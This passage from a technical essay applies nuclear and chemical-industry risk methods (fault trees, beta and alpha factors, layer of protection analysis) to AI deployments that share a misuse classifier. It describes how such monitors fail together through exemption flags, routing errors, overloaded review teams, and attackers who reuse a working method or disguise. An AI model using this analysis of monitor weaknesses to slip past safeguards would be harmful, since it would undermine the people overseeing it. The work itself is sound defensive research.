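A fault tree reaches the same answer with logic instead of a table of states. Let M be the common-cause failure, and let *a* and *b* be ordinary misses in the chat app and the API. Harm occurs in the chat app if M or *a* happens, and in the API if M or *b* happens. For harm in both:

(M or *a*) and (M or *b*)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations: M and M, M and *b*, *a* and M, *a* and *b*. "M and M" is simply M. The two mixed combinations add nothing, since M is enough by itself. The expression therefore reduces to:

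M or (*a* and *b*)

Engineers call M alone and *a* and *b* together the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event at the top of the tree. The probability of that event is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0504, or 5.04%. For harm in all three deployments, the expression is M or (*a* and *b* and *c*), and for harm in at least one, it is M or *a* or *b* or *c*. These expressions give the earlier figures of 5.0% and 10.6%.

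An assessor who has only the final results for the two deployments can't make this reduction, because neither the chat app's figure of 0.069 nor the API's figure shows how much of it came from M. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.48%, less than a tenth of the true 5.04%, because it counts M as two independent failures.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the same mistake as a naming problem. If one failure appears in a tree under two names, software will treat it as two failures. Under an AND gate, a single failure then looks like a double failure, and under an OR gate it is counted twice. In the running example, giving M three names causes both errors, producing 0.033% for harm in all three deployments and 19.3% for harm in at least one. Renaming events in a finished tree is laborious and tends to introduce errors, so the handbook recommends agreeing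 on names before starting. A developer with three assessment teams would therefore need one shared list of classifiers, flags and review queues, with one name for each.

The handbook also shows that even a small share of common-cause failures can dominate the result. If three redundant components each have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, that probability is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Even if the share were only 0.1%, the common cause would still contribute a thousand times as much as independent failures. Nuclear risk assessment has developed methods for estimating this share from data.

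A tree can count a common cause twice in another way. Suppose the developer gives the exemption flag its own event because the flag has caused trouble before. The 5% for M probably already includes such flags, so the developer has to take them out of M. According to NASA, the analyst should keep the general common-cause term, but only for causes that don't appear explicitly elsewhere in the tree.

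Nuclear analysts have had to rebuild their models for similar reasons. They traditionally assessed each reactor separately, even when several shared a site. The IAEA warns that combining these separate models can lose dependencies between the reactors, or count a scenario twice if it affects more than one of them. One approach, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used for the Vogtle plant, is to build a single large fault tree. An AND gate at the top joins the accidents at the selected reactors or fuel stores, and OR gates below it collect the scenarios that could cause each accident. The individual failures are at the bottom, where the analyst can see which ones recur. A developer could do the same with its deployments, but the model would be larger, and the IAEA cautions that such models can take a long time to compute and may need simplifying.

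### Uncertainty about the miss probability itself

So far the calculation has treated the 2% miss probability in a normal year as known. In practice, a developer estimates it from tests. If the estimate is wrong for one deployment, it is probably wrong for all of them, so the deployments' risks are dependent even when nothing breaks. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out the resulting error in 1981, in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculation*.

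Let *q* be the unknown miss probability, the same for the chat app and the API. If someone knew *q*, the chance of a miss in both would be *q*². Since nobody does, the assessor has to average *q*² over the values that *q* might have. Writing E for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread:

E[*q*²] = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*)

The usual shortcut is to square the average, which leaves out the variance. The result is too low unless the assessor knows *q* exactly.

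Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give an example from work at NASA. Two components have the same uncertain failure probability, with an average of 0.10 and a variance of 0.016. Squaring the average gives 0.010 for the chance that both fail. The correct value adds the variance, giving 0.026, which is 2.6 times as much, and 20,000 simulated runs gave the same answer. Squaring the average was correct when they drew the two probabilities independently. The error grows with the uncertainty and with the number of components that have to fail together.

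The same identity reproduces the fault-tree result. Over all years, *q* is 0.02 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05. Its average is 0.069 and its variance is about 0.0456, so E[*q*²] is 0.0048 + 0.0456 = 0.0504. The variance, which the shortcut ignores, accounts for about 90% of the chance of harm in both deployments.

The miss rate in normal years may also be uncertain. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its tests covered the methods attackers use, in which case the classifier misses 0.5% of attempts, and a 10% chance that they did not, in which case it misses 15.5%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of two ordinary misses in a normal year rises from 0.04% to 0.24%. In the running example, this would raise the chance of harm in both deployments only from 5.04% to about 5.2%, because a common-cause failure is much more likely than two ordinary misses.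 If the developer removed most common-cause failures, uncertainty about the tests would matter much more.

Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and warns against confusing it with common-cause failure. A common-cause failure happens to the monitor, whereas a state-of-knowledge correlation means that several estimates rest on the same evidence and will be wrong together. For instance, a common-cause failure might affect all the pumps in one system, while the estimates might be correlated for every pump of that type in the plant. Allowing for one doesn't allow for the other, so a risk model should include both.

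The distinction also affects the case for separate monitors. Three classifiers might share no code, data or machines, but if the developer estimated each one's miss probability from the same red-team exercise, a weakness in that exercise would distort all three estimates. Even if the classifiers fail independently in any given year, the developer would still be overconfident about the chance of them failing together.

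This is easy to correct in a simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, the analyst uses one value of *q* for every deployment to which it applies. Drawing a separate value for each deployment would wrongly assume that the errors are unrelated. Before the simulation, software often discards combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter. NRC warns that it may discard important combinations if it ignores the correlation.

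Shared uncertainty widens the range around the sum of the average harms but doesn't change the sum itself. If the errors in three equally uncertain estimates were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would have a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of one estimate. If all three depend on the same unknown value, the errors don't cancel, and the total's standard deviation is three times that of one estimate.

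### Failures that come and go, and faults that stay

The 5% chance of a common-cause failure can mean two different things. The monitor may fail in some years and recover in others, with a new 5% chance each year. Or it may have a 5% chance of containing a permanent fault, such as a kind of attack it has never been able to recognise. For a single year the numbers are identical. Over ten years they differ considerably, assuming nobody finds and repairs the permanent fault:

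| Over ten years | New 5% chance each year | 5% chance of a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, in units | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Chance of at least one year with harm in all three | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of harm in all three every year | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

A developer whose risk changes will probably have a disaster eventually, but most years will be normal. If the fault is permanent, there is a 95% chance that the disaster never happens and a 5% chance that it happens every year, causing 30 units of harm in total.

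Permanent faults and failures that begin later also call for different evidence. In the example, every deployment faces an attempt each year. If harm is always visible, a year without harm proves that there is no permanent fault, but it is no evidence against a failure that begins the next January. Developers can seldom rely on such proof, because attempts may be rare and harm may go unnoticed. If a single deployment faced a serious attempt in only one year out of ten, a year without harm would reduce the chance of a permanent fault only from 5% to about 4.5%.

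Most failures of shared monitors probably lie between these extremes. The flag that kept Anthropic's biological classifiers off its feedback platforms for eleven months is an example. An assessor needs to estimate both how often such faults begin and how long they last before someone finds them. Treating each month as an independent chance of failure would underestimate the risk of many unprotected months in a row. Testing can shorten such a run if it checks the actual route from the deployment to the classifier.

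### What a developer may add

The IAEA cautions that some risk measures cannot be added together, and several of its warnings also apply to a developer whose products differ more than the three in the example.

Each miss probability is conditional on an attempt having happened, so adding or averaging them directly can be meaningless. The developer should first multiply each one by the number of attempts and the harm per miss. If the API faced ten attempts a year instead of one, and the other deployments stayed the same, expected harm would be 12 × 0.069 = 0.828 units, but a plain average of the three miss probabilities would still be 0.069.

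The sum of the three expected harms, 0.207, would overstate the probability of at least one breach, which is 10.6%, by nearly a factor of two. To get that probability by addition, the assessor has to divide the possible results into outcomes that can't occur together. For a site with two reactors and a fuel pool, IAEA lists seven: damage at each one alone, at each of the three pairs alone, and at all three. The same list works for three deployments. The probability of harm is 1.8% for each deployment alone, about 0.04% for each pair alone, and 5.0% for all three. Adding all seven probabilities gives 10.6%. With ten deployments there would be 1,023 outcomes, which is a good reason to use the formulas for the monitor's states instead.

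To combine risks across deployments, harm has to be defined the same way in each one. Nuclear analysts often define damage to a reactor core by the temperature of the fuel's metal casing, but damage in a fuel pool by whether water still covers the fuel. The IAEA therefore considers it more meaningful to combine radioactive releases or their consequences than to combine the two kinds of damage. A developer has a similar problem if one team counts every dangerous answer in the chat app as a harm, while another counts only completed break-ins by the coding agent.

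Estimates of different quality can distort a total even if the addition is correct. Suppose nobody has tested the monitor on the coding agent, and the assessor cautiously enters a miss probability of 0.5. Expected harm for the three deployments rises to 0.638 units, more than three quarters of which comes from that guess, and work on the chat app and the API seems hardly worthwhile. NRC recommends giving decision makers the separate contributions along with the total, so they can see which are deliberately pessimistic. A more detailed analysis of the coding agent might then be more useful than any improvement to the classifier.

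## Estimating partial dependence with methods from nuclear risk assessment

To calculate the combined risk exactly, an assessor needs the chance of a common-cause failure (5% in the running example) and of an ordinary miss (2%). Developers seldom know the two separately. They are more likely to have one overall figure, such as the average miss probability of 6.9%, and a rough idea of what their deployments have in common. Similarly, nuclear analysts often know roughly how often a diesel generator fails, but have to estimate how often the one next to it fails at the same time.

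### The beta-factor model

One of the oldest methods is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total failure probability, *Q*, between failures of that component alone and failures that strike every component in its group. Beta (β) is the share that strikes the whole group:

failure of the whole group = β × *Q*

failure of one component alone = (1 − β) × *Q*

In the running example, the common-cause failure accounts for 0.05 of each deployment's 0.069, so β is 0.05 ÷ 0.069, or 0.72. The remaining 0.019 comes from ordinary misses.

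A β of 0.72 would be very high for pumps or valves. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) start from a scoring method for hardware that can't give a β above 0.3. They raise the ceiling to 0.999 for software, because redundant controllers that run the same program share its defects. Three deployments behind one monitor are at least as closely tied, since they depend on a single classifier rather than three copies of it.

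### Failures that strike only some deployments

In the beta-factor model, a shared failure always affects the whole group, so the model can't represent a fault that exposes the chat app and the API but not the coding agent. Most nuclear risk assessments use one of two more detailed models, multiple-Greek-letter and alpha-factor. Analysts have used both for more than 30 years, and the standard references are Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780) and a later NRC guide, NUREG/CR-5485.

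The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a letter for each further component. With three components, β is the share of a component's failures that strike at least one other component, and gamma (γ) is the share of those that strike both others:

failure of all three = β × γ × *Q*

failure of one particular pair = ½ × β × (1 − γ) × *Q*

The factor of ½ appears because each component has two possible partners. In the running example, γ is 1 because the common-cause failure always affects all three deployments.

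In the alpha-factor model, analysts count failure events instead of failed components. Alpha-one (α₁) is the share of events that involve exactly one component, α₂ the share that involve exactly two, and so on. Analysts can estimate these shares directly from a list of incidents, but they are easy to confuse with β. Over 1,000 years of the running example, one would expect about 57 ordinary misses and 50 common-cause failures. The common-cause failures affect all three deployments and make up 47% of these 107 events, so α₃ is 0.47. To calculate β, analysts count each affected deployment separately, which gives 57 + 150 = 207 failures. Of these, 72% are shared, so β is 0.72. An assessor who mistook 0.47 for β would put the chance of harm in all three deployments at 3.2% instead of 5.0%.

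As a variation on the example, suppose that a fifth of each deployment's shared failures strike only one other deployment, with its average miss probability still at 0.069:

| | Running example | With some failures in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| γ | 1 | 0.80 |
| α₁, α₂, α₃ | 0.53, 0, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.13, 0.36 |
| Chance of harm in the chat app and the API | 5.0% | About 4.5% |
| Chance of harm in all three | 5.0% | 4.0% |

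The extra detail changes the results only modestly. A developer who doesn't know whether β is 0.3 or 0.7 will gain more from estimating β more precisely than from estimating γ.

Both models normally treat the components in a group as interchangeable, which deployments often are not. The chat app and the API might share routing software that the coding agent doesn't use. Shorthill and colleagues handle such cases with a modified beta-factor model, in which each shared element defines a group of components with its own β. Suppose the classifier contributes 0.04 of the 0.05 in all three deployments, and the routing software contributes the other 0.01 in the chat app and the API. The chat app's betas are then 0.58 for the classifier and 0.14 for the routing software. The chance of harm in both the chat app and the API is still about 5.0%, but for the chat app and the coding agent it is about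 4.1% if the coding agent's average stays at 0.069. Betas that experts estimate separately can add up to more than 1, in which case the analyst has to scale them down.

Overlapping groups can also bring back double counting. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a plant whose risk model placed five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups, such as all five, those from one manufacturer, and those at one reactor. The model's developers wanted to avoid underestimating common-cause failures, but counting the same failure in several groups could lead to an overestimate. NRC now recommends using only one group in that plant's model of each reactor. The modified beta-factor model instead avoids double counting by counting a group's failure only when all its members fail. A failure of only the chat app and the API therefore counts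 only in the group containing just those two.

### From single reactors to whole sites

Nuclear analysts first used these models for redundant equipment at a single reactor, or "unit". A developer's problem is more like that of a site with several reactors. Coman and Poghosyan (2018) report in *IAEA Project* that most nuclear power sites, 138 of 192 worldwide, have more than one reactor.

According to the IAEA's *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*, analysts usually assessed reactors separately. They often added up the results to get a figure for the site. The 1983 study of Seabrook in New Hampshire was an early exception that considered two reactors together. Interest in such studies grew after 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to severe damage to several of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA began work on a method for whole sites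 in 2012, and its *Probabilistic Safety Assessment Benchmarks of Multi-unit, Multi-reactor Sites* collects trial calculations that organisations from many countries made between 2017 and 2022.

Le Duy, Vasseur and Serdet (2014) explain in *Multi Units Probabilistic Safety Assessment* that doubling the risk of one reactor doesn't give the risk of a site with two. A single-reactor model can overstate the risk because it incorrectly handles systems that back each other up. It can also understate the risk because it gives one reactor full credit for shared equipment and staff, and leaves out accidents that spread from the neighbouring reactor. It is hard to predict which errors will be larger. A developer that adds up separate assessments of its deployments faces the same uncertainty.

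### The NRC's two-reactor study

The NRC recently completed a risk assessment of an entire site with two nearly identical reactors. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) presents the results for accidents that damage both reactor cores. The assessment models the plant as it was in 2012, with both reactors running.

#### The search for dependencies

The team looked for dependencies in three phases:

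1. They listed the events that could trip both reactors, meaning shut them down suddenly. These included losses of power from the grid, losses of service water (which cools essential equipment), earthquakes, high winds and certain fires.
2. They looked for shared resources and connected systems. The reactors shared only the switchyards, an alternative power source and some emergency water supplies, plus a few connected buildings and portable pumps.
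3. They considered identical components, equipment close together, shared people and procedures, accidents that spread, and hazards that strike similar structures alike.

In the third phase, the team carried over many common-cause failures from the single-reactor models but found only one new group, a pair of steam-driven feedwater pumps with one at each reactor. The reactors also shared training and procedures, which the team noted could increase or reduce the risk, though analysts generally expect them to reduce it.

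A developer could follow the same order. It would first look for events that challenge several deployments at once, such as the publication of a jailbreak. It would then list shared classifiers, routing software and review queues, and finally look for less obvious links, such as separate classifiers trained on the same written policy. This search doesn't require failure statistics, so it is probably the part of the nuclear method that transfers best.

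#### The formula

The team then assigned coupling factors, which are the assumed chances that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. They used 0.2 for most common-cause failures, and 1.0 for failures in very large groups of components, such as parts of the service water system, and for certain operator actions, such as restoring power from the grid. They also assumed that most earthquake damage at one reactor would occur at the other.

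Cooper and Kuritzky explain that records of common-cause failures in large groups are scarce, so the team chose generic factors meant to err on the high side. These factors were higher than those the NRC's own software generated.

NRC's software handles very large models poorly, so the team worked from the existing results for one reactor. They took the minimal cut sets, or combinations of failures, that made up 95% of the risk, and applied one formula to each:

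frequency for both reactors = frequency for one reactor × *s* × (*f* + *p* − *f* × *p*)

Here *s* is how often the triggering event affects both reactors, divided by how often it affects the first. *f* is the coupling factor, and *p* is the chance that the event would damage the second reactor's core without any coupling. The last term removes the overlap between these two possibilities.

The coupling factor usually matters far more than *p*. In a made-up example, a cut set damages one core once in a million years, with *s* at 1 and *p* at 0.001. Both cores would be damaged once in a billion years without coupling, but about once in five million years, or 200 times as often, with a coupling factor of 0.2. The estimate for damage to both cores therefore depends heavily on a number that the team chose by judgement.

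#### The results

The study puts the frequency of core damage at one reactor at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 8,000 years, and the frequency of damage at both reactors at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 77,000 years. If one core is damaged, there is about a 10% chance that the other is too. That is far below 100%, but squaring the single-reactor figure would have given a joint frequency about 800 times too low.

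| Event that affects both reactors | How often | Chance that it damages both cores | Share of the joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Once in 520 years | 0.4% | 53% |
| Loss of service water | Once in 29,000 years | 9% | 25% |
| Loss of power from the grid | Once in 87 years | 0.02% | 14% |
| High winds | Once in 110 years | 0.009% | 6% |
| Fires | Once in 19 years | 0.0006% | 2% |

The first two columns follow from the frequencies that Cooper and Kuritzky list. Loss of service water is more than 300 times rarer than loss of grid power but contributes nearly twice as much, because it removes something both reactors need. For the most severe earthquakes, the study gives the same frequency of core damage for both reactors as for one, so two separate sets of safety equipment make no difference.

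The seismic results partly reflect the assumption that similar structures fail together. Cooper and Kuritzky report that, in preliminary calculations, this assumption exaggerated the results only modestly, too little to justify a more elaborate analysis.

### Borrowing a coupling factor

The same formula works for two deployments. In the running example, the frequency for one reactor becomes the chat app's 0.069. Each deployment faces an attempt every year, so *s* is 1. With β as the coupling factor, the chance of harm in both the chat app and the API is:

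0.069 × (0.72 + 0.069 − 0.05) ≈ 0.051

This is slightly higher than the exact value of 0.0504 because the 0.069 inside the brackets already includes the common-cause failure. Replacing it with the 0.019 from ordinary misses, and adjusting the overlap to match, gives the exact value.

A developer who has no estimate of β might borrow NRC's usual factor of 0.2. The formula then gives 0.018, about a third of the correct figure. NRC's team considered that factor cautious for two reactors, but it would be far too optimistic for two products behind one classifier. A factor of 1.0 gives 0.069, which is too high but much closer.

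The difference exists because reactors mostly have their own equipment. Matching pumps at two reactors may share a design and a maintenance manual, but they are separate machines. NRC also has some evidence that the links between reactors are weak. Its staff searched 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 for cases that had affected similar equipment at two reactors on the same site. They found 10, six of which involved strainers, the filters that keep debris out of cooling water. Both reactors usually draw water from the same source, so the same debris or ice can block the strainers at each.

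Coman and Poghosyan, however, cite University of Maryland research in which a significant fraction of common-cause failures involved components at different reactors. The NRC database records failures one reactor at a time, so the staff had to infer links from the dates. The staff acknowledge that this could miss some links, such as when a common-cause failure at one reactor has the same cause as a single failure at the other. The count of ten is therefore probably too low.

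NRC used this review to derive an interim rule, which a developer could easily misuse. Under the rule, when a group of components spans two reactors, analysts multiply the alpha factors for shared failures by 0.1. For four diesel generators, this lowers the probability that all four fail from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The 0.1 isn't a coupling factor, because it scales down alpha factors that together made up only about 1.3% of failure events. An assessor who used it as a coupling factor would put the chance of harm in both the chat app and the API at 1.1%.

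O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the alpha-factor model as using an observed ratio between independent and common-cause failures. Borrowing any such factor from another system also assumes that the two systems have a similar mix of failure causes, and there is little reason to expect this of diesel generators and classifiers.

It therefore seems better to sort a monitor's failures by cause before choosing factors. A missing rule in the written policy should get a factor near 1.0 for every deployment whose classifier learned from that policy. An exemption flag on one product's requests should get a much lower factor, unless other products use the same flag. Nuclear analysts are also moving toward sorting failures by cause. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version of the alpha-factor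 model that explicitly includes the causes of failures.

Identical copies of software can fail separately. Shorthill and colleagues describe a software failure as a hidden defect plus a situation that triggers it, so two copies fail together only if the trigger reaches both. For example, a classifier might miss harmful requests that someone spreads over hundreds of steps of a coding task. The same classifier in the chat app would have this weakness too, but it would cause no harm there if conversations are never that long. An assessor could use such a difference to justify a factor below 1.0 if someone has checked what traffic each deployment allows.

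### Equipment and staff that cannot serve everyone at once

Coupling factors describe protection that fails, but shared protection can also work and still be too small for everyone who needs it. EDF's sites with 900-megawatt reactors, for example, have a shared emergency diesel generator that can supply only one reactor at a time. If an accident affects just one reactor, Le Duy and colleagues give that reactor full credit for the generator. If both need it, the most cautious choice is to credit neither. A more realistic model credits one of them, or includes the probability that the other reactor is already using the generator. Coman and Poghosyan likewise assume that a generator shared by two reactors will serve only one.

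Review teams have the same limitation. Suppose three products send their most worrying exchanges to one team, which can review 50 escalations a day. During a campaign of misuse, each product sends 40 a day. Each product's assessor sees that 40 is less than 50 and assumes the team will review everything. But together the products send 120, so the team can review only 42% of those escalations.

| How the assessor credits the team | Chat app | API | Coding agent | Total reviews a day |
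|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for every product | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| No credit for any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for the chat app only | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Fixed order of priority | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal shares | About 17 | About 17 | About 17 | 50 |

Giving every product full credit is impossible because it assumes 70 reviews a day, which nobody will do. Crediting only the chat app is safe but leaves 10 reviews uncredited. Both divisions that add up to 50 are possible, and the right one depends on how the team actually chooses what to read. If the team works through the chat app's queue first, an assessor who gives the coding agent an equal share credits it with reviews it won't get.

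Limited capacity has the same effect on the miss probability as incomplete coverage. Suppose the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful exchanges they read. Their miss probability is 0.10 if they read everything. If they read only 42%, chosen at random, it rises to 1 − 0.42 × 0.90, or about 0.62, and their risk reduction factor falls from 10 to 1.6. The team could do better by reading the most serious cases first, if the classifier's scores show which those are.

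Tired or hurried reviewers may also make more mistakes. In the EDF method, analysts multiply the probability of important human errors by 2, 5 or 10 when a team has to handle accidents at two reactors at once, depending on how many of the team's functions suffer. If the reviewers' own miss probability doubled to 0.20, the overall figure would rise to about 0.67. These multipliers come from expert judgement about control rooms, so a developer would do better to measure its own reviewers' error rate on a busy day.

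Staff can contribute more to dependence than equipment does. In a simplified example, Le Duy and colleagues corrected a single-reactor model for its links with a neighbouring reactor, which doubled the estimated risk for one reactor. Nearly all the increase came from the shared team, whose chance of error they had raised from 0.1 to 0.2. Common-cause failures between the reactors had no visible effect. The example is too artificial to support a general rule, but it shows how an assessor could model the machines carefully and still miss most of the dependence.

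Annual statistics can hide a lack of capacity. Suppose the campaign lasts five days, and the three products together send 30 escalations a day on the other 360. The team then reviews 97% of the year's escalations on the day they arrive. If most of the serious attempts came during the campaign, the relevant figure is still 42%. The campaign also leaves a backlog of 350 cases, a week's work even if nothing new arrives. Whether the delay matters depends on the harm. A review that comes a week late may still be in time to close an account, but it won't take back instructions the user already has.

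### What the nuclear methods lack

Even nuclear analysts have too few records of failures that affect several reactors. With only 10 cases in 33 years, the NRC expected its usual statistical procedure to be unsuitable for estimating the factors. AI developers have published only a handful of cases in which protection failed, and there is no common database for comparing them.

Without records, an assessor can score a system's defences instead. Shorthill and colleagues compare two such methods for estimating β. In the first, experts give each of 19 defences a score between 0 and 1, with lower scores for stronger defences, and multiply the scores. A single low score can make the estimate much too low. If 18 defences are nearly worthless, at 0.99 each, and one is good, at 0.1, β comes out at 0.083, as though the whole system were well protected. The second method adds up weighted scores for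 eight features, including diversity, testing and safety culture, so one good feature can't make up for seven bad ones. For software, Shorthill and colleagues gave more weight to diversity and human interaction, and replaced physical separation with the similarity of the inputs. A developer could adapt this list to monitors. The estimate would still be a judgement, but other people could see which feature they disagreed about.

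Monitors also change faster than nuclear equipment. The NRC can pool 15 years of data on diesel generators from several manufacturers because a generator in 2020 works much like one in 2006. A developer may retrain a classifier several times in a year, and the old version's misses are then a poor guide to the new version's. Records of routing errors and forgotten exemptions should stay useful for longer, since retraining the classifier doesn't prevent them.

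Finally, attackers can choose their next target based on what failed, which an earthquake can't do. A person whom the monitor stops in the chat app may try the API next. A coupling factor based on past accidents will be too low if attackers start taking a method that worked on one deployment and using it on another.

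## Crediting the monitor when one scenario passes it more than once

So far, every attempt has passed through the shared monitor only once, but when an AI agent is involved, a single harmful task can pass through it twice. Suppose someone asks the coding agent for software that breaks into other people's computers. The agent writes a plan and sends it to a model behind the API, which writes the code. The monitor checks the exchange with the coding agent and then the API exchange, and the harm happens only if it misses the task both times.

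### Two passes through the same monitor

An assessor who credits the monitor at each pass multiplies 0.069 by 0.069, gets 0.0048, and claims a risk reduction factor of 210. That would be right if the two checks failed independently. But in a year with a common-cause failure neither check works, so the assessor has to calculate normal and bad years separately:

0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0504

The entire residual risk of this single attempt is 0.0504. The chance of harm in both the chat app and the API was also 0.0504, but that case involved two attempts, and harm in both was only one of several bad outcomes.

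| How the assessor counts | Miss probability | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.069 | 14.5 |
| Two passes, multiplied | 0.0048 | 210 |
| Two passes, with the common cause | 0.0504 | 19.8 |
| Any number of passes | At least 0.05 | At most 20 |

The second pass lowers the residual risk by 27%, not the 93% we would get by treating the passes as independent and multiplying their miss probabilities. If the first check misses, a common-cause failure is probably affecting the monitor that year, so the second check misses with a probability of 73%. Further passes add almost nothing. If a developer halved the chance of a common-cause failure to 2.5%, a single pass would reduce risk by a factor of 22.5, which is more than any number of passes through the present monitor can achieve.

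Even 19.8 may be too high, because it is calculated as if an ordinary miss at the first check made a miss at the second no more likely. If both checks cover the same text, the same classifier will usually give it the same score. If the second check repeats every ordinary miss, the factor is 14.5 again, and if it repeats half of them, the factor is about 17. The second check therefore deserves credit mainly when it covers something new, such as the finished code when the first check covered only the plan.

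The second check must also be able to stop the attempt before it causes harm. If the user can copy dangerous instructions from the coding agent's window, a check in the API does not prevent their misuse. A developer may also decide not to screen traffic from its own products a second time, in which case the assessment would count a check that never runs.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give several safeguards in one scenario. The analyst takes a single cause and a single consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the miss probability of each protection layer. For example, if a control fault occurs once in ten years and two layers miss it with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If that is more often than the company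 tolerates, it needs another layer or a better one.

According to Bridges and colleagues, several companies developed versions of the method separately and published them in 1997, and a textbook followed in 2001. They think analysts have probably performed several million of these analyses since then. The method aims only for the right order of magnitude and relies on rigid rules to make its simple arithmetic valid.

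*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, gives three minimum conditions for crediting a protection layer. The layer must be able to prevent the consequence, it must be independent, and someone must be able to check that it still works. It must be independent of the event that starts the scenario as well as of the other credited layers. If an operator's mistake starts the scenario, the analyst can't credit a safeguard that needs the same operator to act. An AI developer would have the same problem if someone stole an API key whose requests carry a flag exempting them from the monitor. The theft would both start the scenario and let the thief bypass the monitor, so the analyst couldn't credit the monitor.

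The rule applies to people too. Bridges and colleagues don't allow an analyst to use any work group, such as one operating shift, more than once in a scenario. Assigning a different operator from the same team usually fails the test. By the same reasoning, a review team that reads the flags from both the coding agent and the API can count only once in the scenario where the coding agent hands work to the API.

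Under the strict rule, the monitor gets credit for one pass, and the factor is 14.5. When two dependent layers have different miss probabilities, Primatech suggests crediting either the one that misses more often, to be cautious, or the one the scenario reaches first. The strict rule makes little difference for two passes through one monitor. Analysts who work in powers of ten would round both 14.5 and 19.8 down to 10.

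#### How strictly industry applies the rule

Industrial standards committees have allowed exceptions to complete independence. Ed Marszal, a committee member, describes one on the Kenexis *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025). IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic shutdown systems, also limits the credit for a plant's ordinary control system to a factor of 10. His example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. The control system can cause the loss of flow, sound the alarm that tells an operator to respond, and turn the flame down. If complete independence were required, only one of these could go through the control system. The committee considered that too restrictive and allowed two per scenario, so an analyst can't count all three.

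Analysts also apply the rule unevenly. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent the British safety regulator LOPA studies of overfilled tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these studies in detail and found that some handled dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently. Some also divided an initiating event into components and gave each one an error probability, as if the errors were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare.

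An assessor could give the monitor too much credit by treating its checks on an agent's task as independent. If the monitor checks five steps and misses each with a probability of 0.1, multiplying the probabilities gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that it misses all five. The actual chance may be much higher, because a disguise that works on the first step may well work on the other four.

### No credit or partial credit

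In *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*, Jin argues that a risk analysis may be too optimistic if it treats dependent layers as independent, and too pessimistic if it ignores one of them. Jin instead combines an event tree for the scenario with fault trees for the layers, and demonstrates the method on a long-distance gas pipeline. This method counts a shared component once and credits each layer for the parts it doesn't share.

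Such cases are common enough to have their own literature. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) covers layers that are almost independent but share electricity, cooling water or a component, or could be disabled by the same fire. The Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, describes a control loop and an emergency shutdown that close the same valve. If a broken piece of filter jams that valve, both fail, even if their sensors are separate.

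How much the choice matters depends on the size of the shared part. Alijagic (2025), in *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection*, considers two layers against gas leaks and fires. The first isolates the leak and cuts off electrical equipment that could ignite the gas. If that fails, the second releases the pressure and starts the sprinklers. Both layers run on one safety controller, so both fail if it does. In one of Alijagic's examples, the controller's miss probability is 0.0001, so the two layers together can't reduce risk by more than a factor of 10,000.

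Suppose, to complete the example with invented figures, that the unshared part of each layer fails with a probability of 0.01. The three ways of counting then give very different results for the gas system and for two passes through the monitor:

| Risk reduction factor | Two gas layers, one controller | Two passes, one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the layers | About 9,800 | 210 |
| Credit one layer only | 99 | 14.5 |
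| Fault tree with the shared part | About 5,000 | 19.8 |

For the gas system, multiplication overstates the protection by a factor of two, while the strict rule understates it by a factor of 50 and might lead an operator to pay for a third layer that the plant doesn't need. For the monitor, multiplication is wrong by a factor of more than ten and the strict rule by a factor of less than 1.4. The errors differ because the shared controller causes only 1% of each gas layer's failures, while the common-cause failure accounts for 72% of the monitor's.

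The strict rule is also safer when the assessor has misjudged the shared part. Suppose a developer believes the chance of a common-cause failure is 1% when it is 5%. A fault tree for two passes would then give a factor of 96, nearly five times the true 19.8. An assessor with the same mistaken belief who credited only one pass would claim 34, which is still too high, but by much less. A fault tree requires a number for the chance of a common-cause failure, which is the quantity developers know least about. It therefore seems reasonable to give no credit for a second pass through the same monitor unless someone has measured what it adds, and to keep fault trees for layers that share only small, well-understood parts.

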